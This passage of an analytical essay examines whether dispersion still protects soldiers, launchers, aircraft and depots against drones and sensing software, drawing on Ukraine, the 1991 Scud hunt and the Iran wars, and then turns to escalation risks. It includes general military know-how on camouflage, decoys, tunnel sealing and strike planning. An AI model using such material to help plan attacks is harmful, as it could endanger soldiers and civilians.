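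Russia can replace a drone more easily than a skilled pilot. Fried puts basic training at three to four weeks, but gaining experience takes longer. Kunertova and Herzog reported in 2024 that some newly formed Ukrainian units hit with 10 to 15 per cent of their drones, while expert units reached 70 or 80 per cent. If a crew that hits with one drone in eight replaces a crew that hits with three in four, the enemy needs six times as many drones for the same number of hits.

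That estimate may exaggerate the benefit of killing an experienced crew, since expert units probably also have better equipment and choose easier targets. But it helps explain why the Ukrainian corps behind Operation Vivaldi hunted Rubicon's operators as well as their drones. Cutting a communications link that many crews share can have a similar effect, as it did when Russia lost Starlink.

Drone crews protect themselves much as infantry do. Maurin describes pilots who stay underground except when they change shifts or launch a drone. A fibre-optic link also gives the enemy no signal to trace. But enemy infantry can reach crews that drones cannot. One Ukrainian commander told LRT that Russian soldiers had attacked a drone unit's position behind the front before the Ukrainians killed them at close range.

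### Sending robots instead of people

Ground robots protect soldiers by making some of their journeys unnecessary. Ukrainian robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the monthly total reached a record 31,398 in October. That is about 1,000 missions a day, or about three a day for every two kilometres of a 700-kilometre active front.

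These figures come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and count successful missions logged under the ePoints scheme, so they leave out robots that never arrived. Units also have a reason to record as many trips as they can. But a fourfold rise in nine months is too large to dismiss as better record-keeping, and Farrell found that nearly every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion.

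Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for hauling. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how supplies used to pass from large trucks to pick-ups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduced the load and created a pattern that Russian reconnaissance could notice. Robots now cover much of the last stretch. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, roughly 19 out of 20 robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and its robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026, up from 30 tons in January 2025.

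The brigade also says robots carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. These journeys can be slow and dangerous. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded man from 12 kilometres away. An FPV drone hit the robot, which briefly lost contact, but the man survived. In another case, a soldier had been stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back.

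Kostiuk and colleagues list evacuation robots at $20,000 to $70,000 each, so the six lost machines might have cost between $120,000 and $420,000. Few armies would hesitate to pay that to save a soldier's life, and the alternative was to send more people over the same ground. Supply is a harder limit than cost, because in early 2026 a typical unit had only two or three robots for every 30 soldiers and could not risk one to recover another.

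Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine attacks them. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's tally of Russian robot losses since 2022 was only 3,213. Both figures can be right if many hits did not destroy the robot, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that many models keep working after several FPV strikes. Ukraine says the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again, which would expose people the robots had been protecting.

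Robots are much less able to hold ground. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 Ukrainian fighters held five to ten kilometres of front, or between one and two and a half per kilometre. Lee and Kofman had found six per kilometre a few months earlier. Aerial drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and artillery made up for the missing infantry. A soldier quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* liked that robots need no food, water or logs for a shelter. They do need charging, repairs and a working link to an operator.

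Attacking with robots could let an army concentrate its forces again, because it would lose machines instead of lives if a massed attack failed. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) reports that robots in Operation Vivaldi got into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry. But Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent forward without soldiers, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). Axe expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. For now, combat makes up only 2 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot missions, and soldiers interviewed by LRT said people still had to occupy the dugouts.

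### Which protections does better software weaken?

Camouflage is probably the protection most vulnerable to better software. A tired analyst may miss a boot under a net, but a program can check every frame and compare pictures from different cameras. Suppose a net hides a man from an ordinary camera on 80 per cent of passes and from a heat camera on 70 per cent. If all the misses are independent, he stays hidden from both cameras on 56 per cent of passes, and through three passes in a row only 18 per cent of the time. The misses often go together, because thick branches can defeat both cameras, so he would stay hidden more often than these figures suggest.

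Simple decoys have the same problem. If software rejects two of the crew's three dummies because they are cold or have no tracks leading to them, the enemy's chance of choosing the real gun rises from a quarter to a half. Ukrainian analysts already train programs to tell decoy drones from armed ones by their sound, flight path and sensor returns. A dummy that gives off heat and moves would be more convincing but would cost more.

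Better terminal guidance makes jamming less effective. Fried puts the success rate of drones that combine such guidance with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. She also says that developers' tools remain limited and that claims of full autonomy are exaggerated, so those rates may not hold against a soldier running through trees.

Troops deep underground are much less vulnerable. Software cannot find a soldier in an image that shows only earth. It might detect a shelter from footprints, deliveries or repeated visits, but the enemy would still need to get a weapon through the roof or the entrance.

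Destroying a drone or keeping it on the ground also works against any software that depends on its pictures. But the enemy can use other sensors or send another drone, and software may help him do so faster. Software can sometimes improve a poor picture taken in fog, but it cannot keep a small aircraft flying in a gale. Defenders can also use software to recognise the sound of an approaching drone and direct an interceptor towards it.

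### Do shared defences favour grouping?

Ruzic's argument that scattered teams need more jammers also applies to other equipment that soldiers share. Suppose a small jammer protects everyone within 100 metres. Thirty soldiers in a few neighbouring shelters can share one. If they occupy fifteen two-man posts 330 metres apart, they need fifteen jammers and fifteen sets of batteries. With two or three robots for the whole platoon, each would have to supply five to eight posts. Bidochko makes a similar point about Ukraine, where drones force units to scatter and fortify, which increases their need for batteries, jammers and building material and makes deliveries harder.

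Jammers can also interfere with friendly radios and drones. Kostiuk and colleagues say that armies often have to coordinate jammers down to platoon level, which is easier when the platoon's members are close together. A post that relies on a radio-controlled drone for water may have to switch off its jammer to receive a delivery. In the American exercises, the widely spread battalions did not have enough jammers for all their platoons.

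Grouping around a jammer has become less attractive as fibre-optic drones have spread. If the National Guard attacks with the same mix of drones as it has in stock, even a perfect jammer would stop fewer than a third of the attacks. Soldiers gathered around it would still be exposed to the rest, and would make a better target for a bomb.

Other defences work even when soldiers are far apart. An interceptor that brings down a reconnaissance drone helps all the posts below, and so does an attack on the drone's crew. An army with plenty of interceptors can therefore space its soldiers more widely than one that relies on jammers. If an army has neither, its soldiers may be safer in a few covered holes close enough to share a radio and a supply drone, like those at Kotlyne, than scattered singly, provided that one bomb cannot reach them all.

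## Can aircraft, missile launchers and depots still survive by scattering?

Aircraft and missile launchers can still survive by scattering if they also keep moving or shelter underground, but a launcher in hiding cannot fire. In 1991 coalition aircrews hunted Iraqi launchers for weeks, and post-war investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. In 2026 the United States and Israel destroyed or trapped perhaps half of Iran's launchers, and Iranian missile fire fell by about 90 per cent. The bombers that Russia lost on the ground in June 2025 were standing in the open at known bases. Depots have mostly had to move back from the front instead, which makes them less useful to the troops there.

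### Few, large and valuable

Spreading out once protected soldiers partly because killing a single soldier cost the enemy more than it was worth. It doesn't protect a missile launcher or a bomber in this way, because an enemy who finds one will use an expensive weapon on it however far it is from the next. To survive, the launcher or bomber has to stay hidden, leave before the weapon arrives, or shelter under something the weapon cannot break.

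These targets are also tied to particular places. Launchers need roads, firm ground and somewhere to collect missiles. Aircraft need runways and fuel, and a depot has to stay within a lorry's reach of the troops it supplies. An enemy therefore has much less ground to search. But launchers can move much faster than soldiers on foot, and a tanker lorry can look like a launcher on radar.

A launcher reveals its position when it fires, because the flame is visible from far away and from space. The area the enemy must search then grows with the square of the elapsed time. If the launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about six square kilometres after two minutes and 140 after ten. Keeping to roads reduces both areas, but the enemy still has to search each road. A jet 100 kilometres away needs about seven minutes to arrive, whereas a drone already overhead can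 follow the launcher from the start.

### Western Iraq, 1991

In the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scuds, ballistic missiles of Soviet design, from large wheeled launchers. Frontline's *weapons* page gives an American count of 40 missiles fired at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, commanders gave priority to Iraq's air defences, combat aircraft and airfields, and did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the campaign. They had not found the launch sites and hiding places that Iraqi crews had surveyed before the war.

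Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an American study quoted by Frontline, could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. A US Department of Defense paper repeats the survey's finding that most, and possibly all, of the roughly 100 reported hits were on decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors.

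Iraqi crews fired more than 80 per cent of their missiles at night. Strike aircraft crews already in the air saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they could pick out the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases. According to the survey, this was because the sensors could seldom identify a launcher before it reached its next hiding place.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* quotes a harsher judgment from the analyst Norman Friedman, who complained that the Air Force could roam freely over flat country and still not find a handful of launchers that "were not masked in any way". SOF News' *Desert Storm* instead describes camouflage, frequent moves at night, quick departures after firing and sophisticated decoys. The survey's findings on decoys fit this account better than Friedman's. British and American ground patrols also struggled, and Rosenau's *Special Operations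 Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* attributes this to the terrain and Iraqi countermeasures.

The hunt may still have reduced the number of attacks. Iraq fired an average of 14.7 missiles a week, fewer than in its 1988 bombardment of Iranian cities, and the rate generally fell during the war. Air patrols could have kept the crews in hiding longer, but a decision to save missiles would have produced the same pattern.

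### Two hunts over Iran

Israel had better conditions when it attacked Iran in June 2025. On the first night, its agents in Iran attacked air defences and missile launchers with smuggled drones. Israeli aircraft soon flew over western Iran with little opposition, so they could wait near launch areas instead of arriving after a launch. By Israel's count, Iran fired about 370 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the twelve-day war and fewer than 200 in the other eight. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers.

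Iran nevertheless had about 470 launchers when the United States and Israel began a longer campaign on 28 February 2026, according to an Israeli estimate cited in *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. Iran had therefore probably replaced or repaired many of the launchers it lost in 2025, unless Israel's earlier claim was too high. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled around 60 per cent of the 470, according to the same source.

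Later estimates disagree widely. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, reported American and Israeli figures from early April. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), described American assessments made a month later. FDD, a Washington institute that favours further strikes, gave its own estimate in late May in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026).

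| Date (2026) | Whose estimate | Launchers surviving | Launchers trapped underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | About 40% | Probably counted as lost |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% | May count as surviving |
| Early April | Israeli officials | 20–25% | Counted as lost |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% | Iran had reopened most sites |
| Late May | FDD | About 50% | Not separated |

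For a force of 470 launchers, the two April estimates differ by roughly 120 to 140. Much of that difference may be working launchers trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances. They count as losses if we are measuring what Iran could fire that week, but not if we are measuring what it would have after digging them out.

The rise in the American estimate from 50 to 70 per cent is harder to explain. Iran reopened tunnels after the ceasefire of 8 April, but that would raise the total only if the April figure had left out some of the trapped launchers. Otherwise Iran must have repaired or replaced launchers, or the analysts must have changed their methods. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, was asked in the Senate about a similar report that Iran had kept more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers. According to Medill, a student news service, he replied that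 the published numbers "are not accurate", but he gave no number of his own.

All these figures come from governments at war, officials speaking anonymously or analysts relying on both. The 1991 claims did not hold up when investigators checked them, and nobody has published a comparable survey of Iran. Better cameras make that error less likely, but a burning decoy can still be mistaken for a real target.

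### Why missile fire fell faster than launcher numbers

Iran's fire was heaviest at the start. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 174 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and 689 drones by 2 March. On 19 March the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90 per cent since the war began.

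The loss of launchers explains only part of this fall. If half the launchers survived while fire dropped to a tenth, the survivors fired on average a fifth as often as before. Even if only 20 to 25 per cent of the original launchers were still usable, those fired on average 40 to 50 per cent as often. Iran was also saving missiles. FDD reports that Iran relied more on drones towards the end of the campaign, as its missile stock shrank.

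The drop in Iran's missile stockpile is also a poor measure of the hunt's success, because it includes the missiles Iran fired. FDD cites Israeli estimates that Iran began the war with about 2,500 missiles able to reach Israel and had just over 1,000 left by 5 April.

Air superiority probably did much to suppress the launchers that bombs had not destroyed. A crew that expects an aircraft overhead will fire less often and stay hidden longer. This effect lasts only while the aircraft remain, and it requires control of the sky, which neither Russia nor Ukraine has had over the other's rear areas. Air superiority was not enough by itself in 1991, when coalition jets flew over Iraq almost at will but could not tell a launcher from a lorry in the dark.

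Software may have made that task easier, though the evidence comes from another war. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes Gospel, an Israeli program that combines satellite pictures, drone video, phone messages and other data to suggest targets in Gaza. Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year, while Gospel can produce more than 100 a day. Most of those were buildings and compounds, and the program may be much worse at following a launcher that moves after every shot. The published estimates for Iran also do not separate what software found from what agents, radar or pilots found.

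### Tunnels and moving launchers

Britzky and colleagues' sources said Iran's tunnels and caves were a main reason it had not lost more launchers. They also said crews had succeeded in firing and then moving, which made their launchers hard to track. Crews that keep moving rely on dispersion and concealment, while a tunnel base gathers many launchers at one known location and relies on rock to protect them.

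A tunnel's weak point is its entrance, as with an infantry shelter. American planners had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy every site and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They mostly tried to seal the entrances instead. One well-placed bomb could then trap several launchers that, if scattered, would each have needed a separate search. American and Israeli aircraft also attacked bulldozers and other machines that could dig the launchers out.

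By early May, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, including 30 of the 33 along the Strait of Hormuz. Crews could use launchers inside the sites to carry missiles elsewhere, and in some cases they could fire from the site itself.

The fighting that followed showed that much of the force could still operate. PBS's *U.S. and Iran exchange intensifying fire across the Mideast* reports that when the United States struck 90 targets in July, its footage appeared to include missile launchers. Kuwait said it had shot down three Iranian ballistic missiles in the same exchange. At the end of August, American forces hit two rocket launchers that they said were about to fire sea mines, and Iran answered by firing ballistic missiles at an air base in the Emirates, according to Michigan Public's *Attacks flare between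 U.S., Iran after month-long pause* (2026).

Iran has also been rebuilding. *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that an official described the country as "well-stocked" with ballistic missiles in October. The White House rejected that assessment. The official also said that Russia was supplying missiles, so a full stock would not prove that the original one survived. Satellite pictures from November are firmer evidence of rebuilding. *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) cites analysts who saw digging and new buildings at two major bases.

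Britzky and colleagues' sources compared the difficulty of tracking Iran's launchers with the US campaign in Yemen. From March to May 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis kept firing missiles at Israel after the campaign ended, so some of their launchers must have survived. There is no reliable public count of the launchers they lost, which makes it hard to judge how well scattering worked.

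### Aircraft on the ground

An air force can scatter its aircraft only among places where they can land, but moving them between those places can protect them if the enemy takes too long to strike after spotting them. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft away from their usual positions shortly before the invasion in February 2022, and much of Russia's opening missile attack on the airfields missed them. Ukrainian jets have since moved often between airfields, with ground crews bringing fuel and weapons by lorry.

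Scattering protects aircraft less well when a drone can watch the airfield until the missile lands. In July 2024 a Russian drone filmed Ukrainian Su-27 fighters parked in the open in daylight at Myrhorod, well behind the front, as ballistic missiles struck the base. Russia claimed to have destroyed five. Ukraine admitted losses but said Russia had exaggerated them. The fighters' ability to move did not protect them while they were parked.

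Russia's long-range bombers were further away and much easier to find. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened, and pilots in Ukraine steered the drones using Russian mobile phone networks. The security service said that software flew some of the drones along planned routes after they lost the signal.

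Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed. Analysts who studied satellite pictures also found roughly a dozen wrecked or badly damaged. By the American count, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed, close to the rough estimate of 13 drones for each Russian casualty at the front. But a bomber costs tens of millions of dollars, and Russia no longer builds most of the types it lost.

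Spreading the bombers among bases saved some of them from Spiderweb, an operation often taken as proof that distance no longer protects aircraft. The bases were thousands of kilometres apart, so Ukraine had to prepare a separate attack on each, and the operation took about 18 months to plan. A fifth group of drones, apparently meant for a base in the Far East, never reached it because the lorry caught fire. Spiderweb is weaker evidence about dispersion within a base, because the bombers at each one stood close together, uncovered, in places anyone could see on commercial satellite pictures.

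Afterwards, Russia moved many of the surviving bombers to more distant bases, some of them in the Far East. This made another attack harder to arrange but added thousands of kilometres to missions against Ukraine. Solid shelters would have protected the bombers from small drones more directly, because an FPV drone carries too little explosive to break one.

Iran has gone further and put an air base inside a mountain. *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes satellite images of new construction and cleared wreckage there after strikes. The hangars and taxiways are underground, but aircraft still have to come out to take off. Like the missile tunnels, the base is safer from drones than an open apron, but it is easier to block than ten separate airfields.

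### Depots and command posts

Until recently, an army could protect its ammunition and headquarters by keeping them beyond artillery range. Bielieskov explains in *Ukraine is winning the drone war with strike campaign behind Russian lines* (2026) that for much of the war, Ukraine's drones operated either close to the front or deep inside Russia. Ukraine now also attacks the area in between with what Zagorodnyuk calls mid-strike drones, which reach roughly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. According to an Atlantic Council article, President Zelensky named depots, command posts, supply lines and air defences as their main targets in April 2026.

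Taran, who runs a Ukrainian school for drone pilots, writes that the defence ministry increased its purchases of these drones fivefold at the start of 2026 and that strikes quadrupled between February and April. At least 27 Ukrainian units now take part in operations deep behind Russian lines.

Guidance software probably matters more in attacks on aircraft, launchers and depots than in attacks on infantry, because a longer flight gives jammers more chances to break the drone's link with its pilot. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that AI-enabled guidance lets some strike drones operate without that link. Jamming the pilot's signal no longer stops these drones, but RSIS overstates the case when it calls them immune to jamming, because a drone that navigates by satellite can still be jammed off course. A depot is also an easier target for the software than a soldier in a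 wood, because it is large and its location can be loaded before take-off.

Russia has responded mainly by moving depots and command posts farther back. Spotmedia's *How Ukraine won the drone war* quotes a speaker who says they are 100 to 120 kilometres back, with some moved into Russia itself. If a depot moves from 40 to 120 kilometres behind the troops and lorries average 40 kilometres an hour, the round trip rises from two hours to six. If loading time is ignored, the army then needs three times as many lorries to deliver the same load, and all of them must drive through an area drones can reach.

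Splitting up a depot limits the damage from each strike. If an army divides 500 tons of shells among ten barns, a drone that burns one barn destroys a tenth of the stock. But ten barns need ten sets of guards and handlers, and more deliveries that the enemy might notice. Even 50 tons of shells are worth far more than one drone, so small depots are safer only if the enemy cannot find them all.

Russia has added camouflage, decoys, nets over roads and mobile teams that shoot at drones along supply routes, according to another Atlantic Council article. But these defences have to cover hundreds of kilometres of road. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told CEPA, another Washington research centre, that the strikes were making it harder for Russia to mass forces and support its troops at the front. This fits Russia's slow advances in 2026, though Ukraine's short-range drones and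 Russia's loss of Starlink also slowed them.

Russia had done much the same to Ukraine, using drones to strike its supply routes before the summer offensive of 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects* links those attacks to later Russian advances around Pokrovsk, Lyman and other towns. Open Forum's *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia* judges that Russia still appeared to have the advantage at these distances at the start of 2026, thanks to drones with satellite links. Supply has been vulnerable on both sides, even as the side with the better drones has changed.

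Command posts can scatter more easily than depots. A headquarters can divide its staff among several cellars and connect them by buried cable instead of radio. The main drawback is that the staff work together more slowly and awkwardly. Depots hold heavy shells, which an army must still drive to the guns however many barns it hides them in.

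## Would the loss of safe dispersion make wars more likely to escalate?

Losing safe dispersion could make wars more likely to escalate, above all in a crisis between states that each depend on a few valuable weapons and fear losing them to a first strike. Scattered infantry create much less pressure to strike first, because no opening attack could kill enough of them to decide a war. The wars in Ukraine and Iran spread to distant bases, cities and industry, but attacks on nuclear bombers and warning radars did not lead to nuclear use. Large nuclear arsenals also remain very hard to destroy in a single attack, since one that destroys 90 of 100 launchers still leaves ten.

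### The fear of being hit first

The economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which two governments that both want peace can still talk themselves into war. The argument has three premises:

1. Whichever side attacks first can find and destroy much of the other's force.
2. Neither side can protect its force by hiding or scattering it.
3. Each side knows that the other faces the same danger.

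A government may then attack because it expects an attack, and it expects one partly because it knows its rival is just as afraid. In a simple version, attacking first makes sense if

p × S > F, or p > F / S

Here p is the chance that the rival will attack anyway, S is the damage the government expects if the rival strikes first, and F is the damage it expects if it strikes first. If S is 100 and F is 80, the government should attack only when it thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. If better sensors let it destroy more of the rival's missiles in a first strike, so that F falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. The rival can do the same calculation, which raises p for both.

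The weaker side may have more reason to escalate. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, describes the worry that small nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, likewise expected nuclear use to become much harder to deter once a conventional war had begun.

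Governments have so far been more cautious than the formula would imply. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in a disarming strike. He credits alliances, norms, geography and the risk of a conventional war. There have been few such crises, but they show that being able to strike first does not by itself lead a government to do so.

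Another reason to strike early is that destroying drones and missiles before launch saves the defender the cost of intercepting them, which makes launchers urgent targets. Horowitz and Kahn put the cost of an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and that of the Iranian drone it shoots down at about $35,000. When the United States and Israel struck Iran first in February 2026, they reduced its retaliation, but Iran still kept firing for weeks.

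### Blinding the enemy's sensors

An army that can no longer hide from sensors has good reason to attack them. Large radars stay in one place and satellites follow predictable orbits, so both are easier to find than a truck in a forest. Some of these sensors also warn of nuclear attack, and a government that loses one of those may not know whether the enemy is trying to protect its own troops or preparing a nuclear strike.

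The loss of safe dispersion could lead to escalation in the western Pacific, where new US Army and Marine units would use mobile missiles against Chinese ships. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the launchers' survival is in question and that countering Chinese surveillance may be crucial. Jamming and decoys might be enough. If not, protecting a few launchers on an island could require attacks on satellites or on radars in mainland China.

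Ukraine attacked two Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, at Armavir and Orsk. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that American officials feared Russia would see an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. They had raised this officially with Kyiv, according to the Washington Post. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) judged that the Armavir radar was severely damaged. He saw no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar, which was too far away to support Russian operations in Ukraine. Russia had not visibly responded when the Carnegie Endowment published his commentary in June.

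Iran went much further in 2026. On the first day of the war it damaged at least one of the three faces of a large American-built early-warning radar in Qatar, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026). Iran said it used a missile, but Ynet cites assessments that a one-way drone was more likely. The Space Review describes later damage to satellite communications terminals in Bahrain and to an American radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia. The United States responded only with conventional weapons.

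Neither case is a hard test of the argument, because Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the destruction of a radar with a nuclear strike. Russia might have feared that the United States would exploit the gap, but Washington was objecting to the attacks. If China and the United States attacked each other's sensors, each would face an attacker that could follow with a nuclear strike.

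Attacks on satellites are a particular worry. Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay on AI and nuclear deterrence with Sam Winter-Levy, told 80,000 Hours that a state could destroy or impair satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage, then move its launchers through them. She thought this too provocative to be likely in peacetime. The risk of escalation is greatest when the same satellites, or ones nearby, also detect the heat of missile launches.

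A state can reduce the temptation to attack its satellites by using many cheap ones, because destroying a few then achieves little. It can also keep its warning satellites separate from those that guide weapons. An attacker who only wants to hide a convoy can jam a satellite for an hour instead of destroying it.

### Faster decisions and delegation

Software can shorten the time between detection and strike. If the enemy is equally fast, an army that waits for a person to check each step may lose its weapons. Governments could gradually let software make decisions they once reserved for people, and a mistake could spread before anyone could stop it.

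American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). That is more than 300 a day up to the April ceasefire. AI tools helped combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes. The total does not show how carefully people checked the tools' suggestions, and a fixed site that analysts had known about for years would have needed no hurried decision.

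A fast attack on one target also doesn't require a fast decision to start or widen a war. A government can let a brigade strike a tank within two minutes while requiring ministers to approve attacks across a border. The two decisions are harder to separate when the target is a nuclear launcher. If the launcher will be visible for ten minutes, a president who wants to destroy it has less than ten minutes to decide.

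The defender's leaders may also have little time to respond. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes (Pimpale, 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). A government that expects to lose its weapons or its communications in that time might launch at the first warning, or let junior commanders decide whether to launch.

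*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds very few scholars who would automate nuclear use. Those more open to it argue that new weapons leave people too little time to respond, and that AI could make early warning more accurate. Fewer false alarms would make nuclear war less likely. But a leader who trusts a warning more may also act on it sooner, so better software is safest when waiting carries little risk.

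Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which a commander opens only after judging that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Both reduce the need to fire quickly, as long as the weapons can survive an attack. If sensors could find the submarines, Britain could no longer rely on the letters to make waiting safe.

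### Strikes far behind a deadlocked front

If drones stop armies from advancing, governments may look for another way to win. Long-range drones and missiles let them attack power stations, factories and cities without breaking through a front line. The other side retaliates, and civilians far from the front come under attack.

The stalemate in Ukraine does not fully explain the attacks on infrastructure. Kunertova and Herzog report that Russia used drones to damage Ukraine's power grid and transport from the early months of the full-scale invasion, when armies could still advance quickly. The stalemate that followed may have given both sides more reason to continue. In 2026 Russia was aiming to make up to 1,000 long-range Geran-2 drones a day, according to Horowitz and Kahn. If it fired 1,000 in a day and Ukraine shot down 80 per cent, 200 would still get through.

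Precision strike widened the American and Israeli war with Iran even though there was no ground front to become deadlocked. Within a week of the American and Israeli attack, Iran was firing at Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and a strike had also hit Azerbaijan. The attacks reached more countries mainly because Iran had weapons with enough range and American forces had bases around the Gulf.

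### Scattering as a warning sign

A state that fears attack may send its launchers and aircraft away from their bases. Dispersal protects them, but it also makes mobile missiles harder to stop if the state means to fire them. A rival's satellites may detect the move within hours. If the rival mistakes this precaution for preparation for war, it could attack.

The danger is greatest while the move is under way. Suppose 100 launchers leave five known bases at a rate of 20 an hour. An attack in the first minutes could catch nearly all of them, but after four hours only 20 would still be at the bases. A rival that already believes war is coming therefore has a strong reason to attack quickly. Once the launchers have gone, it gains much less from striking first.

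The relocation of American aircraft from Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, illustrates how hard such moves are to interpret. Satellite images from 17 June 2025 showed that the United States had moved unsheltered aircraft elsewhere. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, so anyone who took the move as a sign of war would have been right. Iran fired missiles at the base the next day.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) says that Iran's choice of an evacuated base as its target suggests it was trying to prevent further escalation. Moving aircraft and people away had let Iran retaliate without killing many Americans. Dispersion probably helped end the exchange in this case.

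A state can make dispersal less alarming by keeping some launchers away from their bases at all times, or by practising often enough that departures are routine. Exercises are an imperfect answer because an attacker can use them as cover. Russia described its build-up around Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in February 2022.

Dispersal also carries a risk of accidents. Winter-Levy points out that driving launchers faster, using radios less and giving officers authority to fire would make a force harder to destroy, but would also make a crash, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised launch more likely.

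### Could better sensing make war less tempting?

If sensors and drones make attacks fail, a government has less to gain by starting a war of conquest. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the general argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours, so fear is less likely to drive states into a conflict that none of them wants. He added that it matters whether a neighbour can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

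The front in Ukraine supports the first part. Small groups can still take ground, but an army that needs months to advance 15 kilometres is unlikely to conquer a country quickly. A country that can buy thousands of drones may therefore deter an invader even if its own army is small.

Drones do less well on Jervis's other test, which is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. A drone that defends a trench can also attack an enemy's trench, and one built to destroy an invader's depot can destroy a power station, so a neighbour cannot tell from the number of drones how their owner means to use them.

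Jervis also distinguished how hard it is to take and hold territory from how much a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. Sensing could make conquest harder but a surprise strike more attractive. A few hundred drones may stop an armoured column, which has to cross open ground, and the same cameras may guide an attack on five bombers parked beside a runway.

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit that combination. The United States and Israel could bomb its launchers and nuclear sites without occupying the country, so the difficulty of conquering it did little to deter them. Better defence on the ground removes conquest as a reason for war, but leaves others, such as destroying an enemy's weapons.

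Beliefs about the technology also affect the risk of escalation. Kunertova and Herzog argue that exaggerated claims for new weapons make it harder to judge how a war would go. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about progress in AI affect the risks states take when they use it in nuclear systems. A government that overestimated its sensors could start a disastrous war. A rival that also overestimated them might put its missiles on alert against a threat that did not exist.

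### Accuracy and missile silos

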